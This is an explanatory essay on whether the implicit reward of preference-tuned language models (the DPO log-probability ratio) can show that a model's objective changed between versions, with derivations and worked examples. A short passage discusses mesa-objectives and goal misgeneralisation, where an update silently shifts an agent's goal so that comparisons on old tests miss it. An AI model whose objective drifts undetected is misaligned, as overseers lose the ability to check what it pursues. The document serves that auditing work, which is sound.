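# Implicit Reward Functions of Preference-Tuned Language Models: Can They Show Whether an Objective Has Changed Between Versions?

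## Preference tuning and the search for an objective in a language model

The implicit reward function of a language model scores an answer by comparing the probability the model gives it with the probability an earlier model gave it. The earlier model is usually the one developers started from when they trained the newer one on human preferences. Answers that became more likely during that training score high, and answers that became less likely score low. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematics behind this score in *Direct Preference Optimization* and built a training method on it.

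The implicit reward may also be useful outside training. When developers replace a model with a new version, they or an outside auditor may want to know whether the new version pursues the same objective. A language model contains no written statement of its objective, but the implicit reward might stand in for one, since it is a function that two versions could share. How well it can do so depends on how developers make these models.

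### How developers build a model in stages

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate a response y to a prompt x, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model therefore assigns a probability to any response to any prompt, including responses it would almost never produce.

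In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, such a rule is called a policy. It gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual training set-up for language models treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action. The episode then ends, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

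A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a vast amount of web text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

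Supervised fine-tuning is the first step in that conversion. Developers run the same next-token exercise on prompts paired with good responses, but score the network only on the response, so it learns to answer questions rather than write them. Preference tuning comes next. It works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning has only examples to imitate. Many developers also add a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct and rewards the model accordingly.

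The proportions of the different kinds of training have changed a great deal since InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern. OpenAI trained it with roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 31,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 recipe has about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, went back to supervised fine-tuning on some 800,000 samples, and then trained on general preferences. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists and merge their skills by teaching one final model to imitate them. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Lambert reports that leading models go through many rounds of this kind, and their makers do not publish the details. So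 the update between two versions of a model may be a round of preference tuning, something quite different, or a mixture that outsiders cannot separate into its parts.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to one prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers also use AI systems as judges. They collect data in this form largely because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

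To turn comparisons into something a machine can maximise, developers assume that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the judge's choice reflects it with some noise. The usual assumption about the noise is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If one response has reward 4 and the other has reward 3, the gap is 1, and a judge should pick the higher-reward response with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 for a gap of zero, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.95 for a gap of 3. Rewards of 104 and 103 predict the same choices as 4 and 3, because the formula contains only the difference. The model can be wrong about people. For example, it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

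An explicit reward model is a network that learns to produce such rewards. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model and add one linear layer, which converts the network's final internal state into a single number for each pairing of prompt and response. They then train it to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair of responses is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 lower.

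With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model has learned from responses of a certain kind and is reliable only near them, and a policy that chases its score far enough ends up repeating itself, switching languages or writing nonsense. So the quantity that developers maximise has a second term:

average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

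Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which this stage started. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case, it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy being tuned. This difference, called the log-ratio, is used to calculate the implicit reward. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

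A toy example shows how the penalty trades off against reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one worth 1 more than the other, and the reference model chooses each half the time. A policy that gives the better response 90 per cent of the time gains 0.4 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.37. After subtracting β times the KL divergence, the net gain is 0.36 at β = 0.1 and only 0.03 at β = 1. At β = 2, the penalty exceeds the gain in reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of preference tuning by reinforcement learning still use a penalty of this kind in 2026.

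Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without an explicit reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the log-ratio.

### An objective that nobody wrote down

A traditional chess program has an objective that anyone can inspect. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives one that awards 200 points for a king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn and 0.1 for each legal move available, and deducts 0.5 for each weak pawn. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own and chooses the move that leads to the best value, assuming that the opponent plays to reduce it. If the next version changed the 0.1 to 0.3, a reader could see at once that a pawn was now worth a little over three extra legal moves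 instead of ten.

Real chess engines kept this form for decades. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, a course page at the University of Vermont, prints the function that the engine Stockfish used for the middle game, a short list of eleven terms including piece values, mobility, threats and king safety. With release 16.1, in 2024, the Stockfish team removed the hand-written evaluation and moved entirely to neural networks, so there are no longer any hand-written lines to compare between versions. But unlike a language model, the engine still has a component that returns a number for a position, so an engineer can compare the old and new networks on the same thousand positions.

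No known component of a finished language model scores responses as an objective would. The explicit reward model, if there was one, is a separate network that represents what the developers trained the policy towards. It does not show what the policy learned from that training.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew a distinction central to this problem, between a system's mesa-objective and its behavioural objective. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. When training produces such a network, the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from what the system does, given perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which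 works back from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.

A system need not represent an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and Hubinger and colleagues think most image classifiers are like the bottle cap in this respect. A behavioural objective can be assigned to any system, so assigning one may teach us nothing about it. For example, the bottle cap perfectly maximises an objective that awards 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.

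Researchers can now read some information about a model's goals directly from its internals instead of inferring it from behaviour. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave an open coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, tasks with several steps. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) whose combined output encodes the next step. They fed that output into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was under way. The description matched the code that followed in about 60 per cent of cases when the output came from the end of the preceding line, and in over 90 per cent when it came from the indentation that opens the new line. When they transplanted the encoding into a C++ program, it triggered the same operation in up to 96 per cent of cases. Another language model judged the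 matches and gave credit for partial agreement, so the figures are somewhat generous.

These experiments are evidence that language models represent goals, but only local ones that came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model repeatedly goes back to the prompt for these goals as it writes, comparing the task with its progress so far. If two versions encode "check for palindromes" identically, both have understood the instruction, but this doesn't show whether they would rank a blunt answer above a kind one, or a flattering answer above a true one.

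Inferring goals from behaviour is also difficult. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems". They had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a marked square. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, although the goal stayed the same, so a measure of how well behaviour fits a goal also depends on the model's skill. In another maze they left a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards the key. The model may have a slight preference for keys, or it may have misjudged what the key was for, and its moves alone are not enough to tell which.

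Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle identify a system's goal if the system maximises its reward perfectly, sees its whole environment and generalises without error, and if the observer can design new tests. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Three demands on a comparable objective

It helps to decide in advance what requirements a proposed "objective" of a language model must meet for people to compare it across versions.

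Whatever we compare between versions must exist for every version. An explicit reward model doesn't meet this requirement, because a model tuned by DPO has none, and neither does one whose last update was supervised fine-tuning or imitation of other models.

It must also ignore differences that don't affect which move or response is preferred. Shannon remarked that the king's 200 points were artificial and that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. Changing 200 to 300 alters the formula but not the moves, and so does multiplying all the coefficients by a hundred. In preference tuning, the simplest example is adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt, which no comparison between those responses can detect. The network's raw weights fall far short of this requirement, because any training changes them and two networks with different weights can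 compute the same thing.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the objective should change when the model's goals change, and only then. This rules out the bottle cap's objective, which changes with any change in behaviour, however trivial. It is also a problem for subtler measures, because a version that can solve larger mazes behaves differently from its predecessor but may have the same goals.

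The opposite error, missing a change that did occur, is more worrying. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, so rewarding it for reaching a door is equivalent to rewarding it for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives would send the agent to different places. If an update changed its objective from reaching doors to reaching red things, a comparison confined to the old mazes would not detect the change.

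This demand is also hard to test, because a test requires knowing when the goals have changed, and if a network does not represent an objective, there may be no fact about whether they have. The usable test cases are those in which researchers determined the answer themselves, for example by training a model on a reward function that they wrote.

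## The log-probability ratio as a reward

Preference tuning turns a reward into a policy, and reading an implicit reward reverses this by working out a reward for which a finished policy would be optimal. This is feasible because the objective that developers maximise, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution, which a few lines of algebra can rearrange to give the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give the full argument, which needs only logarithms and averages.

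### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x, and suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the two terms of the objective merge into one average over responses y that the policy produces:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward r(x, y) is the same number as β log exp(r(x, y)/β). With that substitution, the bracket becomes a single logarithm:

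average of β log[ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x) ]

The top of the fraction is the reference model's probability for the response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products would form a probability distribution, except that they don't add up to 1. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function:

Z(x) = sum over y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π_r:

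π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The top of the fraction is therefore Z(x) times π_r(y|x), and the whole objective becomes:

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so training can change only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_r, and its score is β log Z(x).

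So the solution is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β makes rewards count more. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and only 1.1 at β = 10.

Nobody can calculate π_r directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token responses.

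### Three responses, worked in full

The sum is easy to compute when there are only three responses. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | log(tuned / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
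| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.733, and dividing each entry by Z gives the tuned probabilities. This policy scores 0.550 on the objective, which is its average reward of 0.742 minus its KL divergence of 0.192. The reference model scores 0.3, and a policy that always answers A scores 0.307, which is its reward of 1 minus a KL divergence of 0.693.

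Now suppose an observer sees only the two sets of probabilities and wants the rewards back. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, shown in the table's last column. The second is log 1.733 = 0.550, which is the same for all three responses. Each implicit reward is therefore the true reward minus 0.550, and the differences between responses are unchanged. An observer can't recover the shift, because computing Z(x) from the formula requires the true rewards.

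The shift makes the sign of an implicit reward easy to misread. Response B had a reward of zero, yet its probability fell from 0.3 to 0.173, giving it an implicit reward of −0.550. A response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z(x), a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses. A negative implicit reward therefore means that the response lost probability during tuning, perhaps to better ones, not that its original reward was negative.

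The average can mislead in the same way. If the reference model produces the responses, their average implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy changes. In the example it is −0.250. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, used this identity to explain a pattern that had puzzled developers. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned it on good summaries before preference tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during preference tuning, while the gap between them widened. An auditor who tracked the average across saved versions of that model would see the "reward" decline steadily during ordinary training.

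### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

So far the reward came first. In practice, developers have only comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model connects the two. Writing r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the reward gap between two responses is:

[ r̂(x, y₁) + β log Z(x) ] − [ r̂(x, y₂) + β log Z(x) ] = r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)

The term that nobody can compute cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so it can predict human choices from probabilities that any language model provides. In the example, A's reward exceeds B's by 1 under both the true and the implicit reward, so both give a probability of 0.731 that a judge picks A.

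To train a model, developers put the policy being trained in place of π_r and penalise it for each recorded choice:

DPO loss = −log[ 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(x, y_chosen) − r̂(x, y_rejected))) ], averaged over all pairs

Developers use the same penalty to train an explicit reward model, but here the scores come from the log-probability ratio. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the penalty on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. Each training step then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient on each log-probability has size β times the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the judge would prefer the rejected response.

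This weighting stops training when the policy's implied preferences match the judges' choices. Suppose the policy has reached the tuned probabilities in the table, and judges pick A over B in 73.1 per cent of many comparisons. Each of those choices pushes A up with weight 0.269. Each choice of B, in the other 26.9 per cent, pushes B up with weight 0.731, so on average the pushes cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting.

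The DPO paper also tested whether the loss optimises the original objective, using a task where the reward was known. GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, completed film reviews, and a separate classifier scored how positive the texts were. These scores determined the preference labels and also served as the final measure of reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, even when PPO could use the classifier's score directly. However, Lambert writes that several later reports found reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO in quality, though developers still use DPO widely because it is simple. Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B were all trained with DPO or a variant of it.

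Training adjusted the implicit reward of these models directly to fit the preference data, so it is not something an outside observer imposes afterwards. The original DPO code calculates it for each chosen and rejected response.

### Every reward has a ratio, and every ratio a reward

Two reward functions belong to the same reward class if they differ only by an offset f(x) for each prompt. Members of one class predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, under mild assumptions, every reward class consistent with Bradley–Terry contains a member of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), whatever reference model and β the developers fixed beforehand. The log-ratio can therefore represent any such reward up to an offset for each prompt. The theorem also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs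 to rankings of several responses.

The proof is the worked example in general form. For any reward r with best policy π_r, subtracting β log Z(x) from r changes only the prompt offset, so the result is still in r's class. By the inversion formula, it equals β times the log-ratio. The log-ratio times β is therefore the member of the class whose partition function equals 1. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give a partition function of 1.733. After the subtraction, the rewards become 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550, and the partition function is 0.784 + 0.173 + 0.042, which is 1 apart from rounding.

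The converse matters more for comparing versions. For any policy, however it was produced, one can define a reward as β times its log-ratio to a reference model. The partition function is then the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1, and the best policy for that reward is the original policy. This requires only that both models give every response a probability above zero, as language models normally do before sampling software removes unlikely tokens. Every version therefore has an implicit reward, whatever its last update was.

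Every policy maximises its own implicit reward by construction, so the existence of that reward is no evidence about how the policy works or what anyone trained it to do. Such evidence has to come from the link between the implicit reward and the training, and the derivation of that link assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, which real networks only approximate. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO and training with an explicit reward model produce equally good policies, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, if the networks can represent both the true reward and its best policy. If the networks cannot represent both, the two methods can produce policies of different quality.

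### Older forms of the same solution

The formula for π_r is older than language models. It comes up whenever a controller steers a system and is penalized for disturbing it. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) describes a family of such problems that Todorov introduced in 2006, in which a system left alone moves from state to state according to its "passive dynamics". For a pole balanced on a cart, an example in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), these might describe how the cart and pole move when nobody pushes the cart. The controller chooses new probabilities for the next state, and its penalty is the KL divergence between its choice and the passive dynamics. The optimal choice again has an exact exponential formula. The reference model corresponds to the passive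 dynamics, and preference tuning corresponds to the controller's changes.

*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without the KL cost, the control problem has a trivial solution, which is to go to the lowest-cost state with certainty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the same failure in language models. A policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

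They interpret the penalty by treating tuning as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the distribution one holds before seeing any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned policy is the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives by multiplying the two and rescaling. In the three-response example, the prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the evidence is 2.718, 1 and 0.368, and the posterior is 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The same applies to a strict rule, such as that a chatbot must never swear. The evidence is then 0 for texts with curse words and 1 for all others, so the texts without curse words keep their original proportions.

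The implicit reward can be seen as the evidence that would update the reference model to the tuned one. It describes what tuning changed and leaves out whatever the reference model already favoured. If the reference model almost never insults users and tuning doesn't change that, a polite reply and an insulting one both have implicit rewards near zero, even though the tuned model strongly avoids the insult. Treating the implicit reward as a full account of the model's preferences would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the model is indifferent between the two replies.

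Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, build on the same Bayesian picture without starting from a KL penalty. They divide each tuned probability by its reference probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example this gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the distribution that the rewards alone would produce if the reference model favoured no response. They prove that if the preference data encode this distribution, the only reward that leads preference training to the intended policy is β times the log-ratio, up to a constant. In a small synthetic test built to satisfy that condition, DPO came closer to the target than four competing methods. The condition is demanding because the distribution that produces the rejected responses must be related to the target policy by an exact power law. The result therefore supports the log-ratio for preference data that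 meet the condition, but does not show that all preference data do.

### Rewards for single tokens

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = sum over tokens of log( π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) )

Each term is a number anyone can calculate from the two models, but the derivation above says nothing about what it means, because it treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues redid the derivation with each token as a separate action. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and adding a token produces the next state s′. The value V(s) of a partial response is the most that a policy can still earn from there on, after paying the KL penalty. It is zero once the response is complete, and at the bare prompt it equals β log Z(x). For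 the best policy, they find:

β log( π(token|s) / π_ref(token|s) ) = r(s, token) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is an advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much the value of an action exceeds the value of the state in which the policy takes it. Summing these terms over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V at the prompt, as in the response-level formula.

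The earlier example illustrates this if each response has two tokens. A is "probably yes", B is "probably no" and C is "obviously no". The reference model starts with "probably" 80 per cent of the time and follows it with "yes" in 62.5 per cent of those cases. It always follows "obviously" with "no". The overall probabilities and rewards are the same as before, and the model receives the reward only when the answer is complete.

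| Response | Term for first token | Term for second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "probably yes" | 0.180 | 0.271 | 0.450 |
| B: "probably no" | 0.180 | −0.729 | −0.550 |
| C: "obviously no" | −1.550 | 0.000 | −1.550 |

"Probably" has a positive score before any reward is given, because it raises the value from 0.550 to 0.729. The word "no" scores −0.729 after "probably" but 0 after "obviously", where it was the only possible continuation and the value had already fallen. A token's score therefore depends on which other continuations were still possible, so the same word can score differently in two places without any change in the objective.

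Scoring individual tokens brings a new ambiguity. The reward for a whole response is determined up to one offset per prompt. For tokens, one can also choose a number Φ(s) for every partial response s and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of the token that extends s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example, a reward of −1 for "obviously" and 0 for the "no" after it leads to exactly the same policy as a reward of −1 for the finished answer. The token scores are therefore the same in both cases and cannot show whether the reward penalized the word or the answer. If Φ is zero for complete responses, the shaping terms add up to −Φ at the prompt, so a response's total reward changes only by a prompt offset.

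Token scores can still carry useful information about where an answer goes wrong. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested their Reddit model on a correct summary of a post about a job offer and an altered version that changed an entry-level job at $38,000 to a management position at $250,000. The altered salary and job title stood out in the scores, while the other tokens kept similar values. The model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. The researchers present a handful of such cases and call for larger studies.

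In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), researchers trained a log-ratio to tell correct from incorrect solutions to math problems and found that it also scored intermediate steps. Various forms of the method beat the baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems, and extra training on step-by-step labels did not improve the results further. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), researchers computed a log-ratio without any training by running one Llama model under two prompts, one that stated a user's preferred time of day and one that left it empty. The log-ratio was concentrated on the tokens tied to that preference.

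The pattern over tokens can change during training. *Se-DPO*, a 2026 variant of DPO, tracks the size of each token's implicit reward over a training run.

In *Se-DPO* (2026), the ranking of tokens by this measure moved steadily closer to its final order during training, but the top fifth of tokens had only limited overlap with the final top fifth. Comparing the highest-scoring tokens could therefore show large differences between two checkpoints from a single run, even though both were trained on the same preferences.

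## What preference comparisons leave undetermined: prompt offsets and scale

Preference comparisons do not determine a reward function's offset for each prompt or the scale of its rewards, and the implicit reward has the same gaps. An auditor who overlooks these gaps when comparing two versions could mistake a difference that affects no preference or behaviour for a changed objective.

### Why an offset changes nothing

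Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ only by an offset f(x) that depends on the prompt alone.

The Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the gap between two rewards:

[ r(x, y₁) + f(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + f(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The best policy also stays the same. It is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β), and the offset multiplies that product by a factor that is equal for all responses:

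π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) + f(x))/β ) = exp( f(x)/β ) × π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

The partition function Z(x) changes by the same factor, so the factor cancels. This happens because a policy controls the response but not the prompt, so it receives f(x) whatever it answers.

The offset can be any size and can differ between prompts. For example, the three possible answers to a cooking question might have rewards 1, 0 and −1, while the three possible answers to a legal question have rewards 6, 5 and 4. If the legal answers also had rewards 1, 0 and −1, judges would make the same choices and training would lead to the same policy. So neither the choices nor the policy can show whether the worst legal answer is better than the best cooking answer.

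Preference comparisons leave prompt offsets undetermined because nobody compares an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relates this to a classical result about the Bradley–Terry model. For a fixed list of items, comparisons determine all the rewards up to a single constant, provided that chains of wins lead from every item to every other. Chess ratings work in roughly this way, since two players who never meet can still have opponents in common. Preference data for language models instead form separate groups, at least one for each prompt, with no comparisons between them. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, then a comparison between a poem and code is, in the paper's words, "not grounded". A reward model trained on such data still scores both, but the difference between the scores comes from how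 the network generalises across prompts, because the training loss doesn't constrain it.

### Scale and β

The formula for the best policy contains the reward only in the form r/β. Multiplying both by the same positive number c therefore leaves the policy unchanged:

(c × r(x, y)) / (c × β) = r(x, y) / β

Someone who has only the tuned model and the reference model can work out r/β, up to the offset, but needs β to find r. Without β, the same two models are compatible with either a faint preference or a fairly clear one. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. If the log-ratios of two responses differ by 2, the reward gap is 0.2 at β = 0.1, and a judge should pick the higher-reward response 55 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5 the gap is 1, and the judge should pick that response 73 per cent of the time.

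A difference in β can mislead an auditor who compares versions. Suppose developers train two versions from the same reference model on the same reward, the first with β = 0.5 and the second with β = 0.1. A reward gap of 1 appears as a log-ratio gap of 2 in the first version and 10 in the second, as if the preference had become five times stronger. Multiplying each log-ratio by its own β removes the discrepancy if the auditor knows both values and training came close to the optimum. If the last update was supervised fine-tuning, there is no β, and any choice of scale is a convention.

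Preference data contain some information about scale, because a larger reward gap between two responses predicts that a larger share of judges will pick the better one. But measuring that share takes repeated judgments of the same pair, and most large datasets have only one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if the only evidence about a pair is that one response won, the gap that fits best is infinite. In practice the gaps stay finite, largely because a smooth network has to fit many similar pairs. The scale of a learned reward therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on how strongly people preferred one response to the other.

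Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method adds evidence about how strong each preference is. In one version, they rank pairs by how much four annotators agreed, then train the reward model to give larger reward gaps to pairs with more agreement. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Ranking pairs by how quickly annotators answered worked poorly. Because the method compares gaps across prompts, it can put different prompts on a common scale, but it can't determine the prompt offsets, which cancel from every gap.

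### The offset that the log-ratio picks

The log-ratio gives a definite number for every response, but it fixes the offset only by convention. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each reward class contains exactly one function of the form β times a log-ratio to a given reference model. If there were two, differing by f(x), their policies would satisfy π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Summing over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be zero.

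That function is the one for which the reference model's average of exp(reward/β), called the partition function, equals 1. The offset therefore follows from the rule that probabilities add up to 1 and does not reflect how good the answers are. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for both the cooking and the legal question. The implicit rewards are then 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550 for both questions.

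The offset also depends on the reference model. Suppose the rewards are still 1, 0 and −1, but the reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so that the worst answer is the most common. The implicit rewards become 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. The gaps are unchanged, but the best answer's implicit reward has more than doubled because its probability had more room to grow. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a response's implicit reward can't exceed −β log π_ref(y|x). At β = 1, a response that the reference model already gives 90 per cent of the time can't have an implicit reward above 0.105, however good it is.

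### What the mean implicit reward measures

One might summarise a version by the average implicit reward of its responses. The definition of KL divergence shows what this average is:

average over the tuned policy's responses = β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The implicit reward's average over the tuned model's responses is never negative, whatever reward was used in tuning, and its average over the reference model's responses, −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), is never positive. With the original reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the first average is 0.192.

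Suppose developers reverse the reward, so that the three answers are worth −1, 0 and 1, and train a new version from the same reference model. The new version gives the answers with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Its mean implicit reward is 0.323, higher than the old version's 0.192, although it favours the answer that the old version learned to avoid. The mean rose because the reference model favoured the first answer, so training towards the last one had to move the probabilities further. At a fixed β, a higher mean in a new version shows only that it moved further from the reference model than the old one did.

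Gaps between responses to the same prompt don't have this problem. Centring is one way to keep only the gaps. It subtracts from each reward the mean reward of a fixed set of responses to the same prompt. The offset is in both the reward and the mean, so it drops out. In the original example, the plain mean of 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550 is −0.550, and subtracting it gives back 1, 0 and −1.

### Offsets in working reward models

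Offsets matter when someone compares responses to different prompts. Developers do this when they filter training data, for example by keeping the best 30 per cent of a pool of responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the offsets of explicit reward models contribute to such a selection.

Their main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4. Six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters scored all 1,512 responses, and for each model the researchers kept the 454 responses it scored highest. The average rating of the kept responses was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and the best possible selection would give 3.73.

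The researchers then centred the scores by generating twelve more responses to each prompt with two small language models and subtracting the reward model's mean score for those twelve. This did not change the ranking of the four responses to each prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The model with the largest drop lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

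Some prompts had better responses than others, and centring removed that difference from the scores. It replaced between 23 and 50 per cent of the kept responses. The replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced. Centring also lowered the results for two of Anthropic's models that rated responses directly, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5. It made selection worse for all six reward models in a test of instruction-following, and for five of the six in a test of news summaries.

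Three of the six reward models were trained only on pairwise preferences, which leave the offsets undetermined. Their offsets still carried information about quality, and the largest loss came from one of these three. That information must have come from generalisation across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, the correlation between a model's mean score for a prompt and the annotators' mean rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

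The offsets also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the average human rating hardly differs from one prompt to another, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the six models' scores.

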